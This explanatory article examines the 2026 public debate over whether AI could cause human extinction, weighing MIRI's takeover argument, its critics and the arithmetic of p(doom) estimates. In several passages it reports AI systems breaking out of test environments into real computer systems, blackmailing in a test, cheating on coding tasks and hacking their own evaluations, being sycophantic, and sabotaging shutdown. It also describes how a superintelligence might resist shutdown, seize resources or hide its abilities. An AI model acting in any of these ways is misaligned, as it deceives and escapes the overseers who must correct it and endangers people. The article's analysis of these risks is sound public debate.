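# Will AI End Human Life Within a Few Years? The Public Debate and the Record of Earlier Predictions

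## The claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe it could kill everyone, possibly within a few years. They fear systems that do not exist yet, which would be more capable than any person, could design their own successors, and would pursue aims that nobody meant to give them. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the idea for more than a decade, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out much of it. The argument reached the general public in September 2026, after a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

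On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a company feeds a new model enormous amounts of text, images and code, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. Both companies, he wrote, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His statement that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" spread more widely, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

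Coxon's accusation against the companies was milder than many readers assumed. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to withstand the pressure of the race, but never called it fake. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do later. He told CNN that present models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was trying to raise the company's value, though he still owns equity in OpenAI.

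Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the warning as far more explosive once a senior colleague backed it. That colleague, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote on 9 September. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A CNN story, which ran as Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, misreported his figure as under 10%. It also reported his follow-up post, in which he limited the worry to future systems and pointed to the company's own assessment of present ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, had rated the expected harm from known misbehaviour in the company's current models as low.

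That same day, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton on the BBC programme *Newsnight* whether he shared Hubinger's figure. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that in the same answer he said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

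### The basic terms

Extinction is the death of every human being. Forecasting studies usually distinguish it from catastrophe, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. An event that killed 99% of today's 8.3 billion people would leave 83 million alive, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Researchers have no agreed test for it and disagree on whether it is near or even possible. One proposed way to reach it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of making better AI and each generation speeds up the next. Progress that would take human engineers many years might then take far less time. Most of the short deadlines in this debate depend on some version of that process.

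Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims other than those its makers intended. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that this can happen because engineers cannot program a modern AI to behave as they would like. They have training methods that nudge it towards better behaviour, he wrote, but none that does so robustly. Hinton worries that an AI given some ordinary goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

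Researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. People often give one without a date, and they mean different things by doom, so an average of these figures would combine estimates of different outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everybody dies. Axios describes Hinton's older figure of 10% to 20% as his chance of human extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attaches the same range to "AI-driven catastrophe".

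### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes an event, a deadline, a probability and, if needed, a condition. "If the ferry sails tomorrow, there is a 30% chance that it arrives late" has all four. Most public statements about AI and extinction lack at least one, and listeners tend to fill in the missing part.

Four statements that often appear together make quite different claims. Coxon and Hubinger each made one. The third is from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. The fourth is from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and started a team that forecasts how AI will develop and that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

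| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Can a date settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None: "could" | None stated | No |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | More than 10% | None stated | Only in part |
| Soares | Everyone dies | None | "Most likely outcome" | Somebody builds superintelligence | No |
| Kokotajlo | AI starts to improve itself | 0 to 4 years | None stated | None stated | Yes, given an agreed definition |

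Part of Coxon's sentence reports what other people believe, which anyone could check now by asking them. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that the more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" think they are building something that could kill everyone, in a post reproduced by NDTV's *Jacob's Right*. These statements are good evidence that the belief is common among people who work on safety, but much weaker evidence about everyone else in the industry. Coxon's own thread points the other way, since he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

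No outcome would prove this forecast wrong, because even if humanity is alive and well in January 2031, people can still argue that AI "could" have killed everyone. Coxon later gave the *Wall Street Journal* a nearer date, saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That sets a deadline of December 2027, but for loss of control, which might or might not lead to anybody's death, and Coxon still says only that it "could" happen.

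Hubinger gave a probability and a time period for the same event, and his period ends about six years after Coxon's. His "more than 10%" is only a minimum. Someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 90% could both have written it, and they would probably want very different policies. Survival until 2036 would count somewhat against the 90% estimate but hardly at all against the 11% estimate, which implies an 89% chance of survival.

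Because Hubinger attached no condition, his percentage has to absorb every step on the way. Leaving aside routes to extinction that need no superintelligence, the arithmetic is a multiplication:

chance of extinction by 2036 = (chance that somebody builds superintelligence in time) × (chance that it then kills everyone before the deadline)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one researcher puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 55% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 20%, while another puts them at 12% and 90%. Multiplying each researcher's two figures gives about 11%, so they would report nearly the same overall risk while disagreeing sharply about how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon and how likely people are to survive it.

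Soares speaks about the second factor. In a CNN article carried by Scripps News, he said the most likely outcome was "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath". The title of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the condition. His claim has no deadline, so if nobody builds superintelligence before 2060, human survival until then will not count against it.

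Such conditions are common in the debate, and reporters often drop them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". His warning depends on both superintelligence being built and alignment not becoming more robust, and it describes something closer to catastrophe than to extinction. Coxon accepts the label "doomer" in a similarly conditional sense. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he defines it as someone who thinks that people will die "if we don't change what we're doing", so he would not be wrong if governments stepped in and everybody lived.

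Kokotajlo's range of "0 to 4 years" is the easiest of the four to test. It is for when AI will be able to improve itself, and someone could accept it in full and still consider extinction far-fetched, because a great deal would have to happen in between. If the four years pass and people are still doing the essential work of AI research, he will have been wrong. The one difficulty is deciding beforehand how much of that work an AI must do unaided to count as improving itself.

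### From the 2023 statement to the resignations of 2026

The warning has a short public history. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no deadline or probability, which probably helped so many people to sign. A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company, as did Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg counts him among Coxon's forerunners, but in the letter's next line, quoted by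 Gizmodo, Sharma blames "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not AI alone. That summer, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody died, and Coxon himself considers the software involved incapable of causing extinction, but the break-ins showed AI systems doing serious things that nobody had asked for. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, by Lichtenberg's count, signed an open letter asking the US government to support "deliberately pacing" the technology; CNN later put the number near 1,400. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, and Coxon followed within two weeks.

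### The main positions

Soares and Yudkowsky hold that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so nobody should build it. Hubinger and Marks, who have stayed at Anthropic, think the danger is unacceptably high and hope that safety research can reduce it. Proponents of the adaptation view disagree with both positions. They expect institutions, markets and defences to adjust to AI as they did to earlier technologies, and so consider extinction within a few years very unlikely. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument to CNN, saying that recipes for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but law enforcement and supply-chain controls keep the weapons rare. Other critics reject the percentages altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim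 must be one that somebody could "prove or disprove". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks the subject is a distraction and warns in Prospect that those who regulate for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology already in use.

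## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the fullest popular case for extinction. Its argument covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", in the words of Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. Clara Collier complained in her review, *More Was Possible*, that the book does not fully explain its premises. *The Problem*, an essay from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is often clearer. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it independently of the book, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. It says MIRI's research leaders think extinction is more than 90% likely unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

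The argument has five premises:

1. Engineers grow AI systems by training them and do not design them.
2. Training does not reliably produce the aims that the makers intended.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and while the AI stays switched on.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity would get no second attempt.

The argument does not assume that an AI is conscious or hates anybody. When MIRI says that an AI has a goal, it means only that the system keeps steering towards some outcome whatever gets in its way, as the chess program Stockfish keeps steering towards checkmate.

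If the argument's five premises were independent, a reader who thought each one 90% likely would give the conclusion a probability of 59%. To reach MIRI's figure of 90%, the reader would have to be about 98% sure of each premise. The premises are not fully independent, and MIRI argues that many different paths lead to the same end, which would raise the probability. Still, a reader can find every premise plausible and think the conclusion much less likely than MIRI does.

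### Aims that nobody chose

Modern AI systems consist largely of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Laura Hiscott explains in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that during training, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts every weight after each answer, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the system reliably gives intelligent answers, although no engineer decided what any particular weight should do. Hiscott compares this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight.

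Few researchers dispute the premise that people don't understand how neural networks work. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". But little follows from this premise, because people can sometimes predict what a process will produce without understanding its workings. Farmers, for example, bred dependable sheepdogs for centuries without knowing any genetics.

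That makes the claim about aims the more important one. MIRI describes two ways developers could get an AI's aims wrong. They might pick a bad goal that sounds harmless until a very capable system pursues it to the limit. Or they might pick a good goal and fail to get it into the system. MIRI considers the second problem deeper, because training rewards behaviour and cannot directly check the motive behind it. Its main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet it produced people who crave sugar and fat. Those cravings led to good nutrition until people became clever enough to invent junk food. An AI might likewise acquire a stand-in for helpfulness that works well until the AI has new options.

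Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, think the analogy between evolution and AI training fails. They argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They consider training closer to the way a human brain learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but the difference they describe is real, and it makes evolution a poor guide to how far an AI's aims will drift.

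The behaviour of existing AI systems provides more direct evidence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs steer in directions that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Their examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and recognisably human, and so count against the idea that AIs have alien motives. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems.

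They wrote this in November 2025, before AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' computers. Scripps News reported that OpenAI disclosed more cases in September 2026, including an unreleased model that had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". It is now hard to deny that training does not reliably instil the intended aims. The book makes a much stronger claim, that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however people train it. Failures among systems that mostly behave well do not establish that.

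Whether an AI's failings are human or alien matters less for safety than Barnett and colleagues suggest, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish motives could be extremely dangerous. The distinction matters more for extinction, because a human-like tyrant would probably want subjects, while a system with no interest in people would have no reason to keep them alive.

### Resources and the off switch

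The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. MIRI's argument does not require such a wish, because it holds that an AI would seek power as a by-product of pursuing other goals. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, and materials, energy and influence would likewise help an AI achieve almost any goal. A capable enough system would also have reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal, since either would stop it from achieving its current one.

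MIRI describes three ways a superintelligent AI could kill people. It might take the land, energy and materials they need to live. It might kill them to stop them from building another superintelligence with different aims. Or it might build industry so quickly that the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months.

All of this assumes an AI with a lasting goal that has no natural stopping point. Seizing a power station would not help a program that books a train ticket and then stops. MIRI replies that companies want AI for long, difficult projects, which only a system that persistently works around obstacles can finish. That is a good reason to expect more goal-directed systems, but it does not show that they will pursue one unlimited goal across everything they do. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another page on the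 book's website, that present language models do not seem to steer towards the same outcome from one conversation to the next.

The results of experiments on resistance to shutdown are also less clear than they first appeared. Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that a model had sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do.

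Some economists' reasoning suggests a peaceful outcome. According to the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker, because each can specialise. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus into glue. But horses did not die out, because people were fond of them, which supports the sceptics a little. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might find it trivially easy to keep them alive, so a good deal depends on whether training can instil that much concern.

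### Whether a superintelligence would win

MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and do nearly two centuries of thinking every week. A modern army would crush an eleventh-century one because of its technology, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to have a similar advantage over everyone else.

The essay first describes that week as two hundred years of scientific progress, then concedes that thinking is only part of science. Experiments also take time, just as a car that is a hundred times faster does not make the weekly shopping a hundred times quicker, because there is still traffic and time spent in the shop. MIRI answers that a fast thinker would plan like the designers of space probes, who rely on careful preparation and cheap simulations because every real test is expensive. That would help, but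 nobody knows how much of biology or engineering a mind could work out without physical experiments.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objects that the argument confuses intelligence with power. In an article that Information Age republished from The Conversation, he discusses Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips. Walsh jokes that the AI would need planning permission for its factories, and that interest groups would then go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. The joke has a serious point, since very clever people often fail to get their way. But he assumes an AI that acts in the open and obeys the law, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to conceal its abilities or make itself indispensable until nobody could stop it.

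In a December 2025 review in Lawfare, Jakub Kraus listed three questions that the book leaves open: whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### One attempt

Kraus's last question bears directly on the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before an AI can kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, on systems too weak to do much harm, but the methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody to correct it. MIRI compares this to judging whether somebody would abuse great power by watching them play a board game, since a person who knows they are being watched will behave well.

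Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, deny that there is a sharp line between AI that people can switch off and AI that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but could not take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in a similar position, during which people will see problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about someone trying to enslave dragons. How slowly the dragons grow makes little difference, because once mature they will all kill their owner. Barnett and colleagues reply, reasonably, that nobody can learn much about controlling real machines from a story about imaginary animals.

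The argument may depend on how long AIs stay near human level before far surpassing it. *The Problem*, MIRI's essay, says that once an AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips people at it very soon afterwards. In the comments on the essay at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, one reader suggested the milder claim that once AIs become competitive with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years. Another replied that the change "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". A few years with AIs roughly as good as human engineers would give people time to study such systems, and perhaps to use them to defend against later ones.

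The break-ins of summer 2026 were failures from this middle stretch. They were visible, everybody survived, and senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about one of them. That fits the Mechanize account better than a world in which the first serious failure kills everyone. But the break-ins don't show whether corrections that work on today's agents will work on something much more intelligent, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. If recursive self-improvement is fast, there could also be little time to make corrections.

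### Pathogens, robots and nuclear weapons

This argument does not explain how software would physically kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two fears, that people might use AI to make weapons and that people might lose control of the AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which all or almost all humans die, a wider category than extinction, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about loss of control, but much of the evidence about particular weapons concerns human misuse.

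Pathogens are the method mentioned most often. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who used to work at MIRI, told CNN that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI with access to an automated laboratory might not need an accomplice. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks both of them underestimate how difficult the work is. He compared it to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Otherwise, he said, designing drugs would be easy. He expects the supply controls that keep chemical weapons rare to also stop an AI from equipping a laboratory.

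Walsh's article also objects that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and those that kill quickly tend to run out of people to infect. Walsh calls this a rule of biology, but it is better understood as a tendency among naturally occurring diseases, and the designer of a virus would try to overcome it. Still, even terrible epidemics have fallen far short of killing everyone. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and the Black Death, which Walsh calls the deadliest pandemic on record, killed more than a third of Europe's population.

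In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The 153 novices worked in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material, and some had help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups apparently differed by one person. The trial had too few successes to show that AI hindered novices or to rule out that it doubled their chances.

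The result gives no sign that the AI models of mid-2025 turned untrained people into competent biologists, and it supports Xing's view that practical skill is a serious obstacle. It is less informative about the stronger models of late 2026 or about what a trained scientist could do with them. It has little bearing on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which a system far more capable than any scientist would look for experts or an automated laboratory to do the practical work.

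Soares also fears robots that can build power stations and factories that make more robots. He told CNN that such robots would amount to "a new mechanical life form", and that people may pass the point of no return without noticing. CNN's reporter observed that Elon Musk has repeatedly failed to bring his Optimus robot to consumers on schedule, let alone build millions that reproduce. A robot economy would take a lot of visible construction, so this route to extinction would be especially hard to complete before 2030.

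The self-replicating machines could in principle be much smaller. On another page of their website, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Algae therefore show that such things are possible. The same page concedes that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will be able to build something, and it does not tell us how long even a superintelligence would need.

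Nuclear weapons are another possible method. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and follow much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. She pointed out that somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, inside on a USB stick. Walsh sees the same case as a warning, because the worm did get in. He adds that an AI could feed the military false intelligence without any access to the weapons. Even so, he estimates that present stockpiles could kill perhaps half of humanity, mostly through famine in the nuclear winter that followed. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but about four billion people would survive. CNN, however, describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of killing everyone.

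Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who serves on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepts that AI makes some of these dangers worse, but he thinks the actual risk comes more from the weapons themselves than from any imagined future AI. He told CNN that "there are precious few AI people who actually know anything" about the weapons.

Soares thinks these objections miss the point. He said he worries about "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes", because it could start from almost nothing and develop its own or something more advanced. He does not claim to know how it would do this, and thinks nobody could. Xing called this kind of appeal "handwaving". He accepts it in a debate but not as a basis for legislation, which he thinks needs a chain of physical evidence. Walsh ranks five ways AI might end humanity by probability. He puts people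 themselves first, in a society that AI has helped to break, and a way we cannot imagine last.

### The comparison with chess

Soares's reply relies on reasoning that is sometimes sound. Anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. Someone who could always predict them would play just as well as Stockfish. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than we do. Refuting one plan after another would then give little comfort, just as a beginner who has blocked three threats may still lose to a fourth.

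But we trust the prediction about chess because engines have beaten people in countless games, both sides start with the same pieces, and the rules leave enough room for skill to decide the result. Noughts and crosses leaves so little room for skill that no engine can beat a careful player. MIRI argues that real life offers more options than chess and so gives more room to the cleverer side. This is plausible for invention and deception, but less plausible where the obstacle is the time a chemical reaction takes or a shortage of machinery.

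Humanity and the AI would also start from different positions. The essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games in which the stronger player gives up the queen before the first move. The author had a real chance of winning when he played his father on those terms, though he still lost many games. Humanity would start a conflict with a far larger advantage than an extra queen, since it has the power stations, the factories and billions of people, and it owns the computers on which the AI runs. A large enough advantage in skill can overcome a handicap, but nobody knows how large it would have to be here. The AI might also acquire many of these resources peacefully, if companies and governments hand them over because they find it useful.

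The inference is therefore a legitimate reason not to feel safe merely because each known route looks difficult, but it cannot by itself make extinction 90% likely. That would require showing that superior intelligence usually wins under conditions like these, and chess is only one favourable case. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a scientist in 1850, though unable to guess most of the next century's inventions, would not have been "totally helpless", because physics sometimes shows what is possible long before anyone can build it. We could likewise use estimates of speed, energy and materials to work out limits on what an AI could do by 2030, even if nobody can guess its plan.

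### What could count against the argument

Khlaaf's demand that a scientific claim be open to disproof applies most obviously to the final prediction, that everyone dies, since nobody would be left to confirm it. Barnett and colleagues make a more careful version of the charge. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems we already have, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares explain such evidence only after it arrives. They compare the suspicion that a friendly chatbot is hiding its motives to the suspicion that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone. Both are possible, they argue, but neither is worth believing without specific evidence.

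Yudkowsky's defenders can point to some successful predictions. Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes that AIs have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria for their own evaluation, as Yudkowsky warned decades ago. He thinks anyone who follows the evidence should move towards Yudkowsky's view. This behaviour is evidence against the view that AI would remain a passive tool. It is much weaker evidence against people who also expected agents to lie and cheat but think engineers will keep them under control, because they and Yudkowsky predicted the same behaviour. The optimists' view is also untested, since nobody has tried their methods on a superintelligence.

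Engineers can say with confidence that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, because they have tested the underlying theory on other bridges and in the laboratory. The theory of how an AI's aims change as it becomes more powerful has no comparable record of tests. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim may still be true, but the difficulty of testing it is a good reason to doubt anyone who is more than 90% sure.

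If bad behaviour by an AI system raises your estimate of the danger, its absence has to lower it. Suppose, with invented figures, that you think a system is equally likely to have dangerous or safe aims, and that you expect to catch 30% of dangerous systems misbehaving and 10% of safe ones. Catching the system misbehaving raises your estimate that it is dangerous from 50% to 75%, and finding nothing lowers it to about 44%. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly argue that good behaviour should lower the estimate only slightly, because a deceptive AI would behave well too, but they cannot consistently argue that it should not lower it at all.

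Parts of the argument can be tested even if the conclusion cannot. If researchers learned to read a system's aims from its weights and correctly predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, that would undercut the first two premises. MIRI says it would be "incredibly strange" if the pattern it describes, of AI rapidly overtaking humans, broke down for science and engineering, so its confidence ought to fall if AI matched the best scientists for years without pulling far ahead. The book's prediction has no deadline, unlike some of Yudkowsky's earlier ones, so the passage of time alone will not settle much.

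*The Problem* does not list findings that would make MIRI give up its argument. The closest it comes is to say that nobody should build a superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can do so without destroying themselves. MIRI can imagine a theory that would link an AI's behaviour in training to its behaviour once it has real power, and thinks developing one could take several generations of researchers. But the essay also says that the decisive test of such a theory would be to give an AI that power and see what happens. It does not explain what evidence, short of that test, should persuade scientists to agree.

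## The claim of a ten per cent chance, and whether such numbers mean anything

Many people who take the risk of extinction seriously reject MIRI's near-certainty. They expect humanity to survive but think a one-in-ten, or even one-in-fifty, chance of everyone dying is far too high and should govern what states and companies do about AI. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is the best-known figure of this kind. This position is easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's because it requires showing only that nobody can confidently rule out extinction.

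Estimates of the risk vary widely, and few come with a deadline. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He adds perhaps 8% for other ways AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. He considers himself an optimist and reports higher figures from people he respects: about 10% for the philosopher Toby Ord, 20% for the researcher Carl Shulman, and a third each for the forecaster Eli Lifland and for Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

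Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% in an interview, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), but did not say by when. The same paper cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The deadline and condition make Williams's figure more specific than Irving's, but it comes second-hand from a cryptocurrency news site, so some caution is warranted.

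Describing the risk in words instead of numbers would be no clearer. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 30%, and they would not discover that they disagreed.

### Multiplying the steps

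People usually reach such a figure by estimating the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the estimates. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 90% chance that people will build superintelligence, a 30% chance that present training methods would leave it catastrophically misaligned, and a 30% chance that researchers would then fail to solve the problem. He also expects "warning shots", alarming failures that people survive, and gives roughly even odds that these would lead governments to shut the work down. He gives an 80% chance that the AI would be able to kill everyone.

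With exactly even odds on the warning shots, the product is 3.2%. His published 2.6% follows if the chance that no warning stops the work is 40%. A change of ten percentage points in one guess therefore moves the answer by about a quarter. When several guesses move together, the effect is much larger, as these invented figures show:

| Step | Hopeful reader | Undecided reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
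| Somebody builds superintelligence | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Present training methods give it dangerous aims | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Researchers fail to correct them | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| No warning shot leads governments to stop the work | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| The AI is able to kill everyone | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| **All five** | **1%** | **10%** | **30%** |

Neither reader makes an absurd assumption. The worried reader considers each step at most about twice as likely as the hopeful reader does, but ends up with a risk thirty times as high.

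A commenter on the review objected that mistakes in such a chain tend to occur together. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be a treacherous technology, where each of five steps has a 90% chance of going wrong, or a forgiving one, where each has a 36% chance. Each step on its own then has a 63% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the five chances together gives 10%. The correct answer is 30%, because all five go wrong 59% of the time in the treacherous case and less than 1% of the time in the forgiving one. After four failures you should be about 97% sure that AI is treacherous, and raise your estimate for the fifth step accordingly. Bentham's Bulldog says his figures assume the earlier safeguards have failed, but nobody can check whether his intuitive estimates fully account for this.

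In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do). But Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. A few very pessimistic combinations of estimates can pull up the average even if most combinations give a small risk.

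Doubt about one's own judgement can also raise a low estimate. Bentham's Bulldog imagines somebody who starts at 1%, then decides that this figure is 90% likely to be right, with a 2% chance that the true answer is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero. The new estimate is 1.5%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues against him that uncertainty about how AI will go is also a reason not to be very confident that it will go well. A long list of required steps makes either outcome look unlikely, whether it lists what must go wrong for disaster or what must go right for survival.

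A deadline lowers the product further. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives another 25% chance that, within three years of that, people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If these were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%, but on his assumptions it is probably somewhat higher, because recursive self-improvement would speed up both. This is the chance of reaching a point of no return by about 2030, and it doesn't account for whether the AI would want to kill people. So someone can consistently put the overall risk at a third and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

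### What AI researchers answer

All these figures come from people who chose to speak about the subject. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried to find out what the wider field thinks through surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 survey wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered payment and sent many reminders.

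Researchers asked survey respondents what probability they put on AI progress leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, saw a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one limited to cases where people fail to control advanced AI.

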